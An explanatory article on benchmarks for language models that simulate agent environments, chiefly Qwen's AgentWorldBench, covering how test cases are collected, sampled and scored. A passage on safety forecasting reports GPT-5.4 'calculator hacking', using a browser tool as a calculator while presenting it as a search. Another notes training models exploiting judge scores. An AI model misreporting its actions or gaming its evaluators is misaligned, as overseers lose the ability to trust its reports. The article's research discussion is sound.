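# Benchmarks for agent-environment modelling: how they are built, what overall scores hide, and the problem of developer-made benchmarks

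## What it means to model an agent's environment, and why it is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by acting on an outside system, reading what comes back, and acting again. The system might be a Linux terminal, a website, a phone or a company database. A language world model simulates that system by taking the record of what the agent has done so far and predicting, in text, what the system would return next. Developers build such models so that agents can practise, plan or be tested without using the real system. All three uses require predictions that resemble what the real system would do. Researchers call this resemblance fidelity, and benchmarks of environment modelling measure it. In June 2026 the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba published one such benchmark, AgentWorldBench, together with Qwen-AgentWorld, a pair of models it had trained to make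 these predictions.

### The deleted file

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that illustrates much of the difficulty of modelling an environment. An agent at a terminal deletes a file, report.txt, and the terminal prints nothing. Several turns later the agent runs `cat report.txt`, a command that prints a file's contents. The correct response is a file-not-found error.

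The terminal in this example is the environment. Each command is an action, and the terminal's response is an observation, even when it is blank, as it is after the deletion. An action and the observation that follows it form a turn, and the sequence of turns in one attempt at a task is a trajectory. The state is the full condition of the environment, including every file on the disk, every running process and every setting. Observations show only part of the state. For example, deleting report.txt changed the state, but the terminal displayed nothing.

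Suppose the agent had also listed the directory and printed the file before deleting it. The record would then contain the name report.txt and the file's contents, and only the agent's delete command would show that the file was gone. A simulator that copied from the most recent relevant output would print the file again. Long and colleagues therefore argue that a simulator must infer the change when it happens and keep track of it in later turns, since rereading old observations may never reveal it.

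### The prediction as a formula

Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the paper that introduced AgentWorldBench, define a language world model as a function that produces the next observation:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\; o_{\le t},\; a_{\le t})$$

The hat on $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ marks it as a prediction, and $o_{t+1}$ is the reference, which is what the real environment returned. The language model is $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. The term $o_{\le t}$ is all observations up to turn $t$, and $a_{\le t}$ is all actions up to and including the one the agent has just taken. The system prompt, $c$, is the fixed text that precedes this history.

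In a Terminal example from the paper, the system prompt tells the model to act as a terminal, explains which keystrokes the agent can send, and describes the starting machine (Ubuntu 22.04.3, Python 3.10.12, 41 GB of free disk). It then gives a few sample turns and ends with what the paper calls the simulation instruction, which can impose special conditions. Here, the instruction replaces the 41 GB of free disk with only 2 GB, so a large Python package should download normally and then run out of space while unpacking. The description of the starting machine and the special conditions are optional; the other parts are always included.

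These inputs are enough for report.txt, because $a_{\le t}$ includes the deletion command. But if the agent prints a file that it has never opened and did not write, the history doesn't determine the file's contents, and the model can only generate plausible text. A detailed description of the starting state narrows the range of right answers, and Zuo and colleagues found that training agents in simulation depended on supplying one.

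Even when the history determines the answer, working it out can take some effort. In one of the paper's examples, the agent fetches a page from a local server and passes the result to a program that formats JSON data. The server never started because Node.js, the software that runs it, is missing. The fetch command runs in silent mode, so it fails without a message. The formatter receives empty input and prints a particular decoding error, the only output that reaches the screen. In another example, the model had to predict the size in bytes of a file whose contents had appeared several turns earlier. It reached the exact figure, 53, by counting characters one at a time, including the invisible line breaks.

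### Observations and the state behind them

The formula has no term for the state. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, write it in explicitly. They treat the environment as a process with two steps. The action moves the environment from its current state $s_t$ to a new state $s_{t+1}$, with probabilities $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The new state then produces an observation, with probabilities $\Omega(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})$. Putting the steps together gives the distribution that a world model tries to match:

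$$\mathcal{P}(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s_t, a_t)\; \Omega(o_{t+1} \mid s')$$

For each state $s'$ that the action might lead to, the formula multiplies the chance of reaching that state by the chance that it produces this observation, then adds up the results. For `cat report.txt`, the sum reduces to a single term because the file is either there or gone.

However, the model never has the state $s_t$. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent in a company's digital workspace, where the state may include millions of files along with service configurations and system logs. That is too much to fit in a prompt, and access rules block part of it anyway, so the model has to use the system prompt and the history instead.

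So a model can predict the observation correctly and still have the state wrong. When the agent deletes report.txt, the correct prediction is a blank, and a model writes a blank whether or not it has registered the deletion. Scoring the `cat` turn can distinguish these two cases, but scoring the deletion turn alone cannot.

The problem gets worse when the model runs as a simulator. In next-observation prediction, the test supplies the real history at every turn, so a mistake on one turn does not affect later ones. In a running simulation, the model's own predictions become part of the history, which Long and colleagues write as $\hat{h}_{t+1} = (\hat{h}_t, a_t, \hat{o}_{t+1})$. If the simulator once prints the contents of report.txt, the history now implies that the file exists, and the agent will plan accordingly. Their system, Trace2Env, keeps an explicit record of the current state, separate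 from the transcript, and updates it after each action. It treats any fact missing from that record as unknown, so the simulator does not assume a file is absent merely because nothing has mentioned it yet.

### AgentWorldBench and its seven domains

Qwen released the Qwen-AgentWorld model and its benchmark, AgentWorldBench, together on 24 June 2026, according to *千问发布原生语言世界模型Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a short item from the Chinese business-news outlet Yicai. The model comes in two sizes, 35B-A3B (35 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at any one time) and 397B-A17B (397 billion, with 17 billion active). The team trained both on data from more than 10 million trajectories. Qwen's model card for the smaller version has downloadable weights and points to the benchmark, the evaluation code and the prompts. AgentWorldBench contains 2,170 test cases, which the team drew from the runs of strong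 agents on existing task sets. A judge model scores each prediction on five dimensions, and the larger Qwen-AgentWorld came first by less than half a point out of 100.

The cases fall into seven domains. Zuo and colleagues illustrate each with an action and the observation that Qwen-AgentWorld predicted for it:

| Domain | Example of an action | Example of an observation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls over MCP | Query a Notion database for equipment marked "Expired" or "To be returned" | A JSON list of the matching records |
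| Search | Extract US presidential election results from Wikipedia | A table covering 60 elections |
| Terminal | Run `make` to compile a C project | The compiler's output, with warnings and the final linking step |
| Software engineering (SWE) | Run a Python script | An error trace showing that the program ran out of memory |
| Android | Tap "Buy Now" on a product page | The checkout screen |
| Web | Click "View Details" on a job listing | The full job posting |
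| Desktop OS | Choose File, then Print, in a spreadsheet program | The print settings and a preview of the document |

MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. The software-engineering domain overlaps with Terminal, but its agents also have tools for reading and editing the files of a code repository. Zuo and colleagues class Search as stateless, meaning that anything carried over from one turn to the next is in the conversation itself, whereas a terminal or a desktop has an internal state that each action can change.

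The benchmark represents Android, Web and desktop OS screens as text. For most of them, this text is an accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons, fields and labels that software exposes to screen readers; Android has a close equivalent, the view hierarchy. In the paper's illustrations, the model writes the next screen as HTML, which a browser can render as an image for a person to inspect. Using text allows one model and one format to cover all seven domains, but it omits whatever the tree does not record, such as the look of an unlabelled icon. A good score on Android therefore reflects page structure and wording more than appearance. Zuo and colleagues list adding screenshots as future work.

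### What the models are for

One use is training, since an agent can practise against a simulated terminal or search engine without anyone setting up the machines behind it. Zuo and colleagues say they want access to environments that are otherwise out of reach, such as proprietary systems or operations that nobody can undo, and control over how an environment behaves. They say cutting costs is not their reason. A simulator can follow an instruction to return intermittent errors, or partial results that force the agent to make another call, so the agent can practise often on cases that are rare in real systems. A simulator can also invent a whole world. For search agents, the team built 1,000 fictional settings, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. An agent cannot answer questions about these settings from memory, so it has to learn to search.

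Long and colleagues instead build their simulator from logs of past sessions, because an organisation may have these logs but lack the code or data needed to reproduce the system itself.

World models also let an agent try an action in simulation before taking it. Agents tend to do better when they can explore several courses of action and keep the best one, which is easy if each attempt gets its own copy of the environment. A company's live workspace usually can't be copied, so if one attempt deletes a record, it is gone for the others too. Li and colleagues propose a simulator that predicts what each action would return and sends only read-only queries to the real workspace, so no attempt changes it.

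The agent can also make the predictions itself. Zuo and colleagues describe a mail-server task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of terminal work, in which the server kept rejecting a recipient. After training in observation prediction, their agent correctly predicted that the server checks recipients before it consults its routing rules, and it turned to the list of recipients. Before that training, the same agent had the order backwards, kept adjusting the routing and ran out of time. This case clearly shows how accurate prediction can help an agent complete a task, but it is a single example that the developers picked.

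Simulated environments are also used in safety testing. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes estimating how often a new model will misbehave by taking recent conversations, replacing the old model's last reply with one from the new model, and counting the failures. With coding agents, rerunning the tool calls on live systems would be difficult and potentially dangerous, so OpenAI had another language model simulate the calls, using 120,000 trajectories from its employees' use of agents. In a test where a discriminator tried to tell simulated runs from real ones, giving the simulator extra resources raised the simulated runs' win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% is chance. Those resources included the code repository, a database of past tool responses and the original run, which a simulator would not have in an untried situation.

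A safety forecast can be badly wrong when the test environment differs from the real one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", where a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. For ordinary chat traffic, without the simulated coding tools, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test and production environments, and estimate that with a perfect match their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. An unfaithful environment can make a model look much safer than it is, which is a strong reason to measure a simulator's fidelity before relying on its results.

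### The difference from ordinary agent benchmarks

Ordinary agent benchmarks measure whether an agent finishes a task. MCPMark, for example, has 127 multi-step tasks in services such as GitHub and Notion, and a script checks whether the agent achieved the intended result. SWE-Bench Verified counts the software issues that an agent resolves.

In next-observation prediction, the model under test takes the role of the environment instead of the agent. It is given actions that have already been recorded, and its score depends on how closely its predicted text matches what the real environment returned, regardless of whether the task succeeded. If the agent mistyped a command, the model should predict the error message, not the output the agent wanted. A failed trajectory can therefore be as useful as a successful one. Each turn can also become a separate test case, whereas an ordinary benchmark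 would record one pass or fail for the whole run.

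## Collecting the test cases

A test of next-observation prediction needs recordings of real environments, and whoever collects them must decide whose actions to record and which turns to keep. For AgentWorldBench, the Qwen team ran agents on nine existing sets of agent tasks and split the recordings into single-turn cases. Text-game researchers have made several of these decisions differently.

### Running the agents

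The task sets include Tool Decathlon, OSWorld-Verified and two versions of Terminal-Bench. Zuo and colleagues chose established sets instead of writing their own tasks so that the cases would resemble the work agent developers currently target. They made at least one exception by taking some of the software-engineering cases from what they call an "in-house SWE benchmark". Software engineering is the largest domain, so this exception matters when judging whether the choice of sources favours Qwen's own model.

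The team ran agents on these tasks in the real environments. It used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Terminal-Bench 1.0 and the in-house set, which it collected early, and Claude Opus 4.6 for all other text tasks. On the screen-based domains (Android, Web and desktop), it added three Qwen models to make the actions more varied, bringing the total to five agents. The environment's true response to each action became the reference observation.

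An agent's raw record mixes its reasoning with its actions, so the team deleted the reasoning and kept only the pairs of action and observation. A real terminal receives only keystrokes, and a model simulating the terminal should get the same input. The reasoning could also reveal the answer, since an agent often writes down what it expects a command to do.

Zuo and colleagues also drew the training data and test cases from separate sources, so that a high score would reflect generalisation rather than memorisation. Both sets still cover the same seven kinds of environment.

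### Cutting trajectories into cases

Any turn in a trajectory can become a test case, but the team took only five from each text trajectory: the first turn, the last turn, and three drawn at random from those in between.

Zuo and colleagues include the first turn because the model has no history to work from, and in a running simulation a mistake there would affect everything afterwards. They include the last turn because it has the longest history and depends most on what earlier actions changed. They add middle turns to cover ordinary work, such as chains of tool calls and recovery from errors, and to keep the first and last turns from dominating the results.

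In a 20-turn Terminal trajectory, the rule keeps turns 1 and 20 and draws three of the other 18, such as turns 6, 11 and 15. For the turn 6 case, the model receives the system prompt, the five real turns before it and the sixth action, then predicts the sixth observation. For the turn 20 case, it receives 19 real turns instead of five.

Finally, to limit the cost of running the benchmark, the team kept a random half of what it had collected. It probably kept or dropped whole trajectories, so the 20-turn trajectory would have entered the benchmark with all five of its cases or not at all. Long and colleagues, who used four of the domains to test Trace2Env, counted 354 Terminal cases from 76 trajectories, or 4.7 per trajectory, and 4.8 per trajectory for software engineering. If the team had sampled individual cases instead, the 20-turn trajectory would have kept only two or three of its five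 on average. Trajectories with fewer than five turns would explain why the published averages are slightly below five.

The rule gives the first and last turns of a trajectory a lot of weight. Turns 1 and 20 are 10% of this trajectory but 40% of its cases, because the rule always takes them and takes any given middle turn only one time in six. Suppose a model scores 40 on the first turn and 60 on every other turn. It averages 56 over the five cases but 59 over all 20 turns. A builder who wants to estimate quality over a whole trajectory of $T$ turns can correct for this by weighting each sampled middle turn by $(T-2)/3$, which is 6 here.

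Scores in the screen-based domains can't be corrected this way. The team deliberately picked harder turns there because some operations, such as typing text into a field, are too simple to test much. But its description of the sampling gives no rule for what made a turn hard, so nobody can use these scores to estimate a model's accuracy in ordinary phone or browser use. A score of 60 on Android also means something different from a 60 on Terminal, where the turns were mostly chosen at random.

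### The resulting benchmark

The four text domains account for 72.4% of the 2,170 cases. The table combines the published shares with the trajectory counts that Long and colleagues recovered for the domains they used. The case counts for Search, MCP and desktop are calculated from the shares.

| Domain | Share of cases | Cases | Source trajectories | Cases per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 21.8% | 472 | 99 | 4.8 |
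| Search | 21.1% | about 458 | – | – |
| Terminal | 16.3% | 354 | 76 | 4.7 |
| MCP | 13.2% | about 286 | – | – |
| Android | 9.2% | 200 | 92 | 2.2 |
| Web | 9.2% | 200 | 118 | 1.7 |
| Desktop OS | 9.2% | about 200 | – | – |

The cases vary greatly in length. An MCP case averages 59,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), because its system prompt includes the full definition of every available tool. Terminal cases are the shortest, averaging 12,900 tokens. One pass through the MCP cases takes about 17 million tokens of input, almost four times the 4.6 million for Terminal, even though MCP has fewer cases.

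### Real systems or text games

Earlier benchmarks took their test cases from text games, in which the player types commands and a program works out what happens, keeping an exact record of every object and its condition. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called ByteSized32-State-Prediction from such games and tested GPT-4, then a leading model. They concluded that it was still an unreliable simulator. The dataset has 76,369 state transitions from 31 games, with 2,954 set aside for testing, according to *RLVR-World* (2025), which used it to train world models.

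In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used five text environments: a simulated household (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (SciWorld), a set of exploration games (TextWorld), a mock online shop (WebShop) and a collection of software tools (StableToolBench). Like the Qwen team, they gave the model a real history and had it predict the next response. But they counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the actual response exactly.

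This strict standard is fair in a game because the builder can reveal the hidden state to the model. In ALFWorld, Li, Wang and colleagues gave the world model a list of the contents of every closed cupboard, which were hidden from the agent. When the agent opens cabinet 3, the model can therefore predict that there is a mug inside. With a real computer, a builder can describe the starting state in some detail but can't list the contents of every file. Games are also easy to run, so the builder can try any action in any state and see what happens.

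Games may be too easy, though. After training on 40,000 trajectories per game, a 7-billion-parameter model predicted 99.87% of ALFWorld responses and 98.60% of SciWorld responses exactly. A benchmark can hardly distinguish between good models when scores are that high. Exact matching also becomes less reliable as environments become more open. TextWorld can describe the same state in several ways, so a correct prediction may fail the exact-match test. In StableToolBench, all seven models that Li, Wang and colleagues tested without special training scored zero.

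Recordings from real systems contain the messy outputs that a simulator will have to produce, but they are hard to extend. Long and colleagues could collect new trajectories for Terminal and Web. For Android and software engineering, they had only the published cases because the environments behind the benchmark's recordings were not available. If a prediction differs from the reference in one of these two domains, nobody can rerun the action to check whether the real system might also have produced the predicted output.

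Program-generated environments are a middle option. Long and colleagues used three from EnvScaler: a diet-management platform, an online shop and an employee-benefits portal. These have realistic tools and a database that the builder controls. They also seem easier. Under the same five-part marking scheme, GPT-5.6 Sol with a plain prompt scored between 77 and 89 on them, and between 54 and 66 on the four AgentWorldBench domains.

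Real recordings are the better main source for a benchmark meant to predict performance on terminals and websites, because a near-perfect score on a text game like ALFWorld is little evidence that a model can predict a compiler's output. Games are more useful for finding out why a model fails, since the builder can look up the game's true state at any point.

### Whose actions to record

All of AgentWorldBench's text cases come from Claude models. Zuo and colleagues argue that the benchmark should test whether a simulator can support the most capable agents. They say strong agents place greater demands on a simulator because they make long sequences of tool calls and recover from their errors.

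However, a simulator used for training often serves a weaker agent. In one of Qwen's own experiments, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B practised inside the simulator, and it is unlikely to act like Claude Opus 4.6, especially early in training. A simulator might respond badly to a weaker agent's clumsy commands even if it responds well to skilled ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this. They trained world models on GPT-4o's trajectories, let seven different agents play inside them, and then replayed the agents' actions in the real game. In TextWorld, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded as often in the replay as when playing the real game directly, but GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 71% as often. They suggest that weaker agents take actions unrelated to the goal and so drift away from anything in the training data. Weakness can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 2.5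 Flash won every TextWorld game when playing directly but had a replayed success rate of only 76%.

They then tested whether training on a mixture of agents would help, by comparing a SciWorld model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories with one trained on 1,000 trajectories from each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, the mixture raised replayed success from 49% to 81% of its usual rate. GPT-4o-mini rarely wins at SciWorld, so this was an increase of only roughly 12 to 20 successful games out of 200. Of the three other agents outside the mixture, one improved, one stayed the same and one got worse, and the changes cancelled out.

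So the case for mixing agents rests more on reasoning than on this experiment. A simulator has to respond to whatever its agent does, and a test recorded from one agent covers only the kinds of actions that agent tends to take. The Qwen team accepted this argument for its screen-based domains, where it used five agents. A benchmark builder could apply it to the text domains by recording at least one weak agent and reporting its cases separately, so that they don't affect the score for strong agents.

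The test cases may also contain too few mistakes in some domains. Li, Wang and colleagues kept both failed and successful trajectories without adjusting the proportions, so the mix varies widely from game to game. In their tests GPT-4o won 99% of TextWorld games but only 35% of SciWorld games, so almost none of its TextWorld trajectories would be failures. A builder who wants errors in every domain may have to create some, for example by running misspelled commands or tool calls with missing arguments in a disposable copy of the environment. Invented mistakes are easy to produce but may not resemble the ones agents make, which is another reason to record a weak agent.

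### Turns on which nothing changes

A mistaken action often leaves the environment unchanged, so a benchmark with many such turns can reward a model just for predicting no change. *RLVR-World* reports results separately for test cases where the state changed and where it did not. One of its trained models was right on 73.57% of the unchanged cases, 33.14% of the changed cases and 57.01% overall. These figures imply that about 59% of the test cases were unchanged, so a program that always returned the current state would score about 59%, slightly better than the trained model.

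One remedy is to leave such turns out. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household activities in a robot simulator, kept only the moments when something in the scene changed, such as a door opening or a hand grasping a drill. The Qwen team removed unchanged turns from its training data for screen-based domains because most came from a slow system or network and would have taught the model to copy the previous screen.

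Removing all test cases in which the state stays the same would go too far, because knowing that an action will fail is part of knowing the environment. In one ALFWorld game that Long and colleagues describe, the agent used a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The correct prediction was that nothing would happen, but a model with an ordinary prompt predicted that the object had been put down. This is a serious mistake, and a benchmark restricted to changed states would miss it. It is better to keep such cases and report them separately, alongside the score of a program that always copies the previous state as its prediction.

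### The history is always real

The main limit of this design is that every case supplies the real history, so the model never has to make predictions from a history that contains its own earlier errors. In the 20-turn trajectory, suppose the model wrongly predicts at turn 6 that a package installed successfully. The prompt for turn 11 still contains the real error message from turn 6.

This weakens one of the reasons for always including the first turn. An early error would do the most damage in a running simulation, but in the benchmark it counts as one failed case out of five, the same as an error on the last turn.

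The real history also helps the model considerably. By turn 20, the prompt contains nineteen real outputs from the same machine, which show what its command prompt looks like, which programs it has and how its error messages are worded. A simulator running on its own would have only its earlier predictions to go by. The last turn is a mixed test of long-context ability because the model has more changes to track but also more real examples to imitate.

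This limit is difficult to remove with recordings alone. Once a prediction differs from what really happened, a sensible agent would choose a different next action, and the recording has no reference observation for that action. The builder would need a live environment to supply one. Text games have a major advantage here because they can be run live. Li, Wang and colleagues could test single predictions on real histories and then replay whole games, and Long and colleagues also used ALFWorld and SciWorld to test complete interactions.

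### Cases that share a trajectory

Cases from one trajectory have the same task, the same machine and much of the same history. If a model misunderstands how a particular project builds its code, it may lose marks on all five. Terminal's 354 cases therefore contain less information than 354 cases from separate trajectories would. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with a standard formula:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

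Here $n$ is the number of cases, $m$ is the number per trajectory, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two cases from the same trajectory. $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. For Terminal, it ranges from 354, the total number of cases, if $\rho$ is 0, to 76, the number of trajectories, if $\rho$ is 1. With a $\rho$ of 0.3, chosen only as an illustration, it is about 169. Web has only 200 cases, but they come from 118 trajectories, so its $n_{\text{eff}}$ would be about 165 at the same correlation.

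Long and colleagues therefore treat the trajectory as the independent unit when they calculate error margins. In their comparisons of Trace2Env with ordinary prompting on Terminal and software engineering, the margins were less than a tenth wider than they would have been if each case were treated as independent. Both systems answered the same cases, so much of the shared difficulty probably cancelled out. Dependence between cases from the same trajectory probably matters more for a single model's score than for the difference between two models.

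The Qwen team ran into a version of this problem in training. When it took several turns from each trajectory for reinforcement learning, the examples shared long stretches of text and training quickly collapsed, so it switched to one turn per trajectory. The collapse doesn't show that five test cases per trajectory are too many for a benchmark, but a builder could adopt the same rule. Terminal would then need 354 trajectories instead of 76.

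*ENACT* draws its 8,972 questions from only 29 trajectories, about 309 from each. In each question, the model has to put shuffled images or actions into the right order. *ENACT* creates new questions by choosing different sets of moments from the same trajectory, and a trajectory with 30 usable moments offers about 30 million ways to choose ten. This method can test many sequences with little extra work, but the questions still cover only 29 activities.

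Separate trajectories can also be related. Trace2Env uses records of earlier sessions. For the Android cases, Long and colleagues built these records from the benchmark itself, dividing the trajectories into five groups so that no trajectory could help with its own cases. Trace2Env with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.3 points higher than ordinary prompting on cases whose app also appeared in another group, and 0.6 points lower on the rest. Knowledge of an app evidently carries over from one trajectory to another, so trajectories in the same app are not fully independent. The same may be true of the Web cases, whose 118 trajectories cover only four sites.

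A builder can make all this easy to check by labelling each case with its trajectory, task and app or site. In AgentWorldBench, distinct Android trajectories share identifiers, so Long and colleagues had to separate them by working out which cases began with the same history.

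## Scoring a predicted observation

A benchmark has to measure how close a predicted observation is to the reference. Comparing the two texts character by character works badly because it doesn't distinguish differences that would mislead an agent from harmless ones.

Suppose an agent at a terminal writes a settings file containing the line `port=8080`, and two turns later changes the port to 9090. It then sends a command that prints the file and the installed compiler's version, and starts a program in the background. Linux assigns each new program a process number, which the terminal displays. The table shows what the real terminal returned and what two models predicted.

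| Output line | Real terminal | Stale prediction | Sound prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings file | `port=9090` | `port=8080` | `port=9090` |
| Compiler | `gcc (Ubuntu 11.4.0-1ubuntu1~22.04) 11.4.0` | `gcc (Ubuntu 11.4.0-1ubuntu1~22.04) 11.4.0` | `gcc (Ubuntu 11.3.0-1ubuntu1~22.04) 11.3.0` |
| Process number | `[1] 18204` | `[1] 42731` | `[1] 42731` |

The stale prediction would wrongly indicate to the agent that its edit had failed. The sound prediction differs from the real output only in the compiler's version and the process number, and few tasks depend on either. The version did not appear in the system prompt or the history, and no model could have predicted the process number.

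### Comparing the texts

Exact matching fails both predictions. It would never let the wrong port through, but it can't separate the stale prediction from the sound one, and it would fail any output that contains a time or a process number. For StableToolBench, where every untrained model had failed exact matching, Li, Wang and colleagues added a looser measure, word-level F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

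$P$ is the share of the predicted words that appear in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the prediction. Each version of the output above has seven words when split at spaces. The stale prediction shares five words with the reference, for an F1 of 0.71, and the sound prediction shares four, for an F1 of 0.57. Word overlap scores the harmful prediction higher because the compiler's version takes up more words than the port.

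The StableToolBench results also look odd as a measure of understanding. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a small and older model, had the highest F1 of the seven untrained models, at 13.94 out of 100, and GPT-5 had the lowest, at 8.02. GPT-5 probably understands software tools at least as well as GPT-4o-mini, and may have scored lower only because it phrases its outputs less like the reference.

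Embeddings are meant to get around differences in phrasing. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), by researchers at Columbia University, Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College, describes a training method called RWML that measures the distance between a prediction and the real result in this way:

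$$d(\hat{o}, o) = 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{o}), E(o)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the embedding model, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A prediction passes if the distance is below a fixed threshold. The researchers found that this pass-or-fail score was harder for a model in training to exploit than the distance itself, and that embeddings were harder to exploit than a judge model's marks.

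Embedding similarity suits short descriptions, such as a text game's list of the objects on a table, where order and wording hardly matter. It seems much less suitable for terminal output. The embedding model turns the whole output into one list of numbers, and one wrong digit in a long file probably changes those numbers very little, so both predictions in the example would probably pass.

### Judging the content

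A judge model can instead read the predicted and real observations and decide whether the difference matters. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. The judge received the task, the current observation, the action, the real result and the predicted result, and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the prediction correctly described how the action changed the environment.

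Their experiment gives some evidence that such verdicts depend on what a prediction says. They trained one copy of a model to predict the true results of actions in ALFWorld, and another to predict real observations that belonged to different actions. The judge accepted 57% of the first copy's predictions and 27% of the second's, compared with 46% before training. Both copies had learned from real ALFWorld text, so a judge that only checked whether a prediction sounded like the game should have scored them about equally.

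It is hard to judge a long output with a single yes or no, though. If a model predicts 200 lines of a build log and gets one wrong, the judge has to decide whether that mistake is enough to fail the whole prediction, and the verdict doesn't show what kind of mistake it was.

A rule-based check doesn't need a judge. For the settings file, a short program could pass any prediction that contains `port=9090` and doesn't contain `port=8080`. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same prediction, but it would also pass a nonsensical prediction that happened to include `port=9090`.

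AgentWorldBench mainly uses a rubric, in which a judge model separately marks different aspects of the prediction. The table compares how each method would score the two predictions. The rubric marks are worked out by hand below.

| Method | Stale prediction | Sound prediction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fails | Fails | Counts harmless differences as errors |
| Word-level F1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | Gives every word the same weight |
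| Embedding similarity | Probably passes | Probably passes | Can miss small, decisive details |
| Yes-or-no verdict | Should fail | Should pass | Hides the size and kind of error |
| Five-part rubric | 3.2 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 | Can give a harmful prediction a middling score |
| Rule-based check | Fails | Passes | Ignores everything outside the rule |

For terminals and websites, combining a rubric with rule-based checks seems best, since each covers much of what the other misses. The field has been moving away from exact matching, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, describes a shift towards measuring whether predictions are useful to an agent.

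### The AgentWorldBench rubric

In AgentWorldBench, the judge compares the prediction with the real observation and gives a mark from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* defines them as follows:

- Format covers layout. A Terminal prediction needs the right command prompt, the echoed command and correct line breaks, and an MCP prediction needs the right JSON structure. A wrong file name in the right place loses nothing here.
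- Factuality covers the correctness of what the output states, such as file contents, search results and the values that tools return.
- Consistency covers agreement within the output and with earlier turns. If the agent deleted a file, it should stay deleted.
- Realism covers whether the output behaves like the real system, judging by the reference. Numbers should be plausible, and a package installation should go through its usual stages.
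- Quality covers completeness and length. The prediction should include all the important information in the reference without running much longer.

The judge doesn't hold every part of an output to the same standard. The Qwen team divides content into three types:

| Type of content | Standard | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Must match the reference exactly | Echoed text, the result of a calculation, a file written earlier in the session |
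| Already present in the environment | Must have the right format and be plausible | Installed software versions, a file that the agent has never opened |
| Runtime metadata | Must have a valid format and a value in a reasonable range | Times, process numbers, memory addresses |

This solves the problem with exact matching. The port is deterministic because the agent set it, so the judge should penalise 8080. The compiler was already present and the process number is runtime metadata, so the judge should accept any reasonable value for either.

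However, the standard for content already in the environment is lenient. If an agent opens an existing file for the first time, a model can invent the contents and still earn full marks. That is fair to the model, but an agent working in the simulation might act on settings that the real machine doesn't have. The overall score mixes these cases, where high marks show only that a prediction was believable, with deterministic cases, where they show that it was right. A benchmark builder could label each case by its main type of content and report the deterministic cases separately.

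The standards also vary by domain. The MCP judge allows some variation in live figures such as counts and measurements. The Search prompt doesn't use the three types, and under it every fact in the reference counts as correct. According to the paper, a Search prediction that contradicts the reference answer gets zero for Factuality, although the scale starts at 1.

For Android, Web and desktop screens, the prompts give the judge a checklist of visible details, including the active window, the typed text, any open dialog and the scroll position. They also cap Factuality and Quality at 2 each if a prediction gets the main effect of the action wrong, and cap Realism at 3 if either Factuality or Consistency is 2 or below.

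### Marking a prediction by hand

Applying the published Terminal prompt to the stale prediction gives marks like these, assuming that the model reproduced the echoed command and the next command prompt correctly:

| Dimension | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | All three lines have the right layout and order |
| Factuality | 2 | The only deterministic line is wrong |
| Consistency | 2 | The output contradicts the agent's earlier edit |
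| Realism | 4 | The values are plausible, but a real terminal would have shown the edit |
| Quality | 3 | The output has the right length but lacks the new port number |

The marks total 16 and average 3.2. Another judge could reasonably give 1 for Consistency or 5 for Realism, because the Terminal prompt defines each dimension but not the difference between a 2 and a 3. The sound prediction would get 5 on every dimension.

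An average of 3.2 seems high for a prediction whose one important line is wrong. The layout gets full marks whatever the file contains, and in a simple average this offsets the error. The dimensions also overlap. One wrong number here lowers four of the five scores, although *Qwen-AgentWorld* calls the dimensions "orthogonal", which would mean that each measures something separate. A model's five averages therefore shouldn't count as five independent pieces of evidence.

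The same mistake would lower the score more on a phone screen. Suppose an agent changes the port in a phone's settings app and the model predicts a screen that still shows 8080. The limits in the Android prompt would reduce Realism to 3, Quality to 2, and the average to 2.8. Android and Terminal scores are therefore not comparable, even for models that make the same kinds of mistakes.

### Converting marks to a score out of 100

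The benchmark averages the five marks and converts the result to a scale of 0 to 100. Neither the paper nor Qwen's model card gives the formula. The conversion belongs to the last of the three steps in the released evaluation program, which are called infer, judge and score. For an average mark $\bar{m}$, there are two obvious possibilities:

$$S = 25(\bar{m} - 1) \qquad \text{or} \qquad S = 20\,\bar{m}$$

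The first formula turns a mark of 1 into 0, and the second turns it into 20. The stale prediction would score 55 with the first and 64 with the second.

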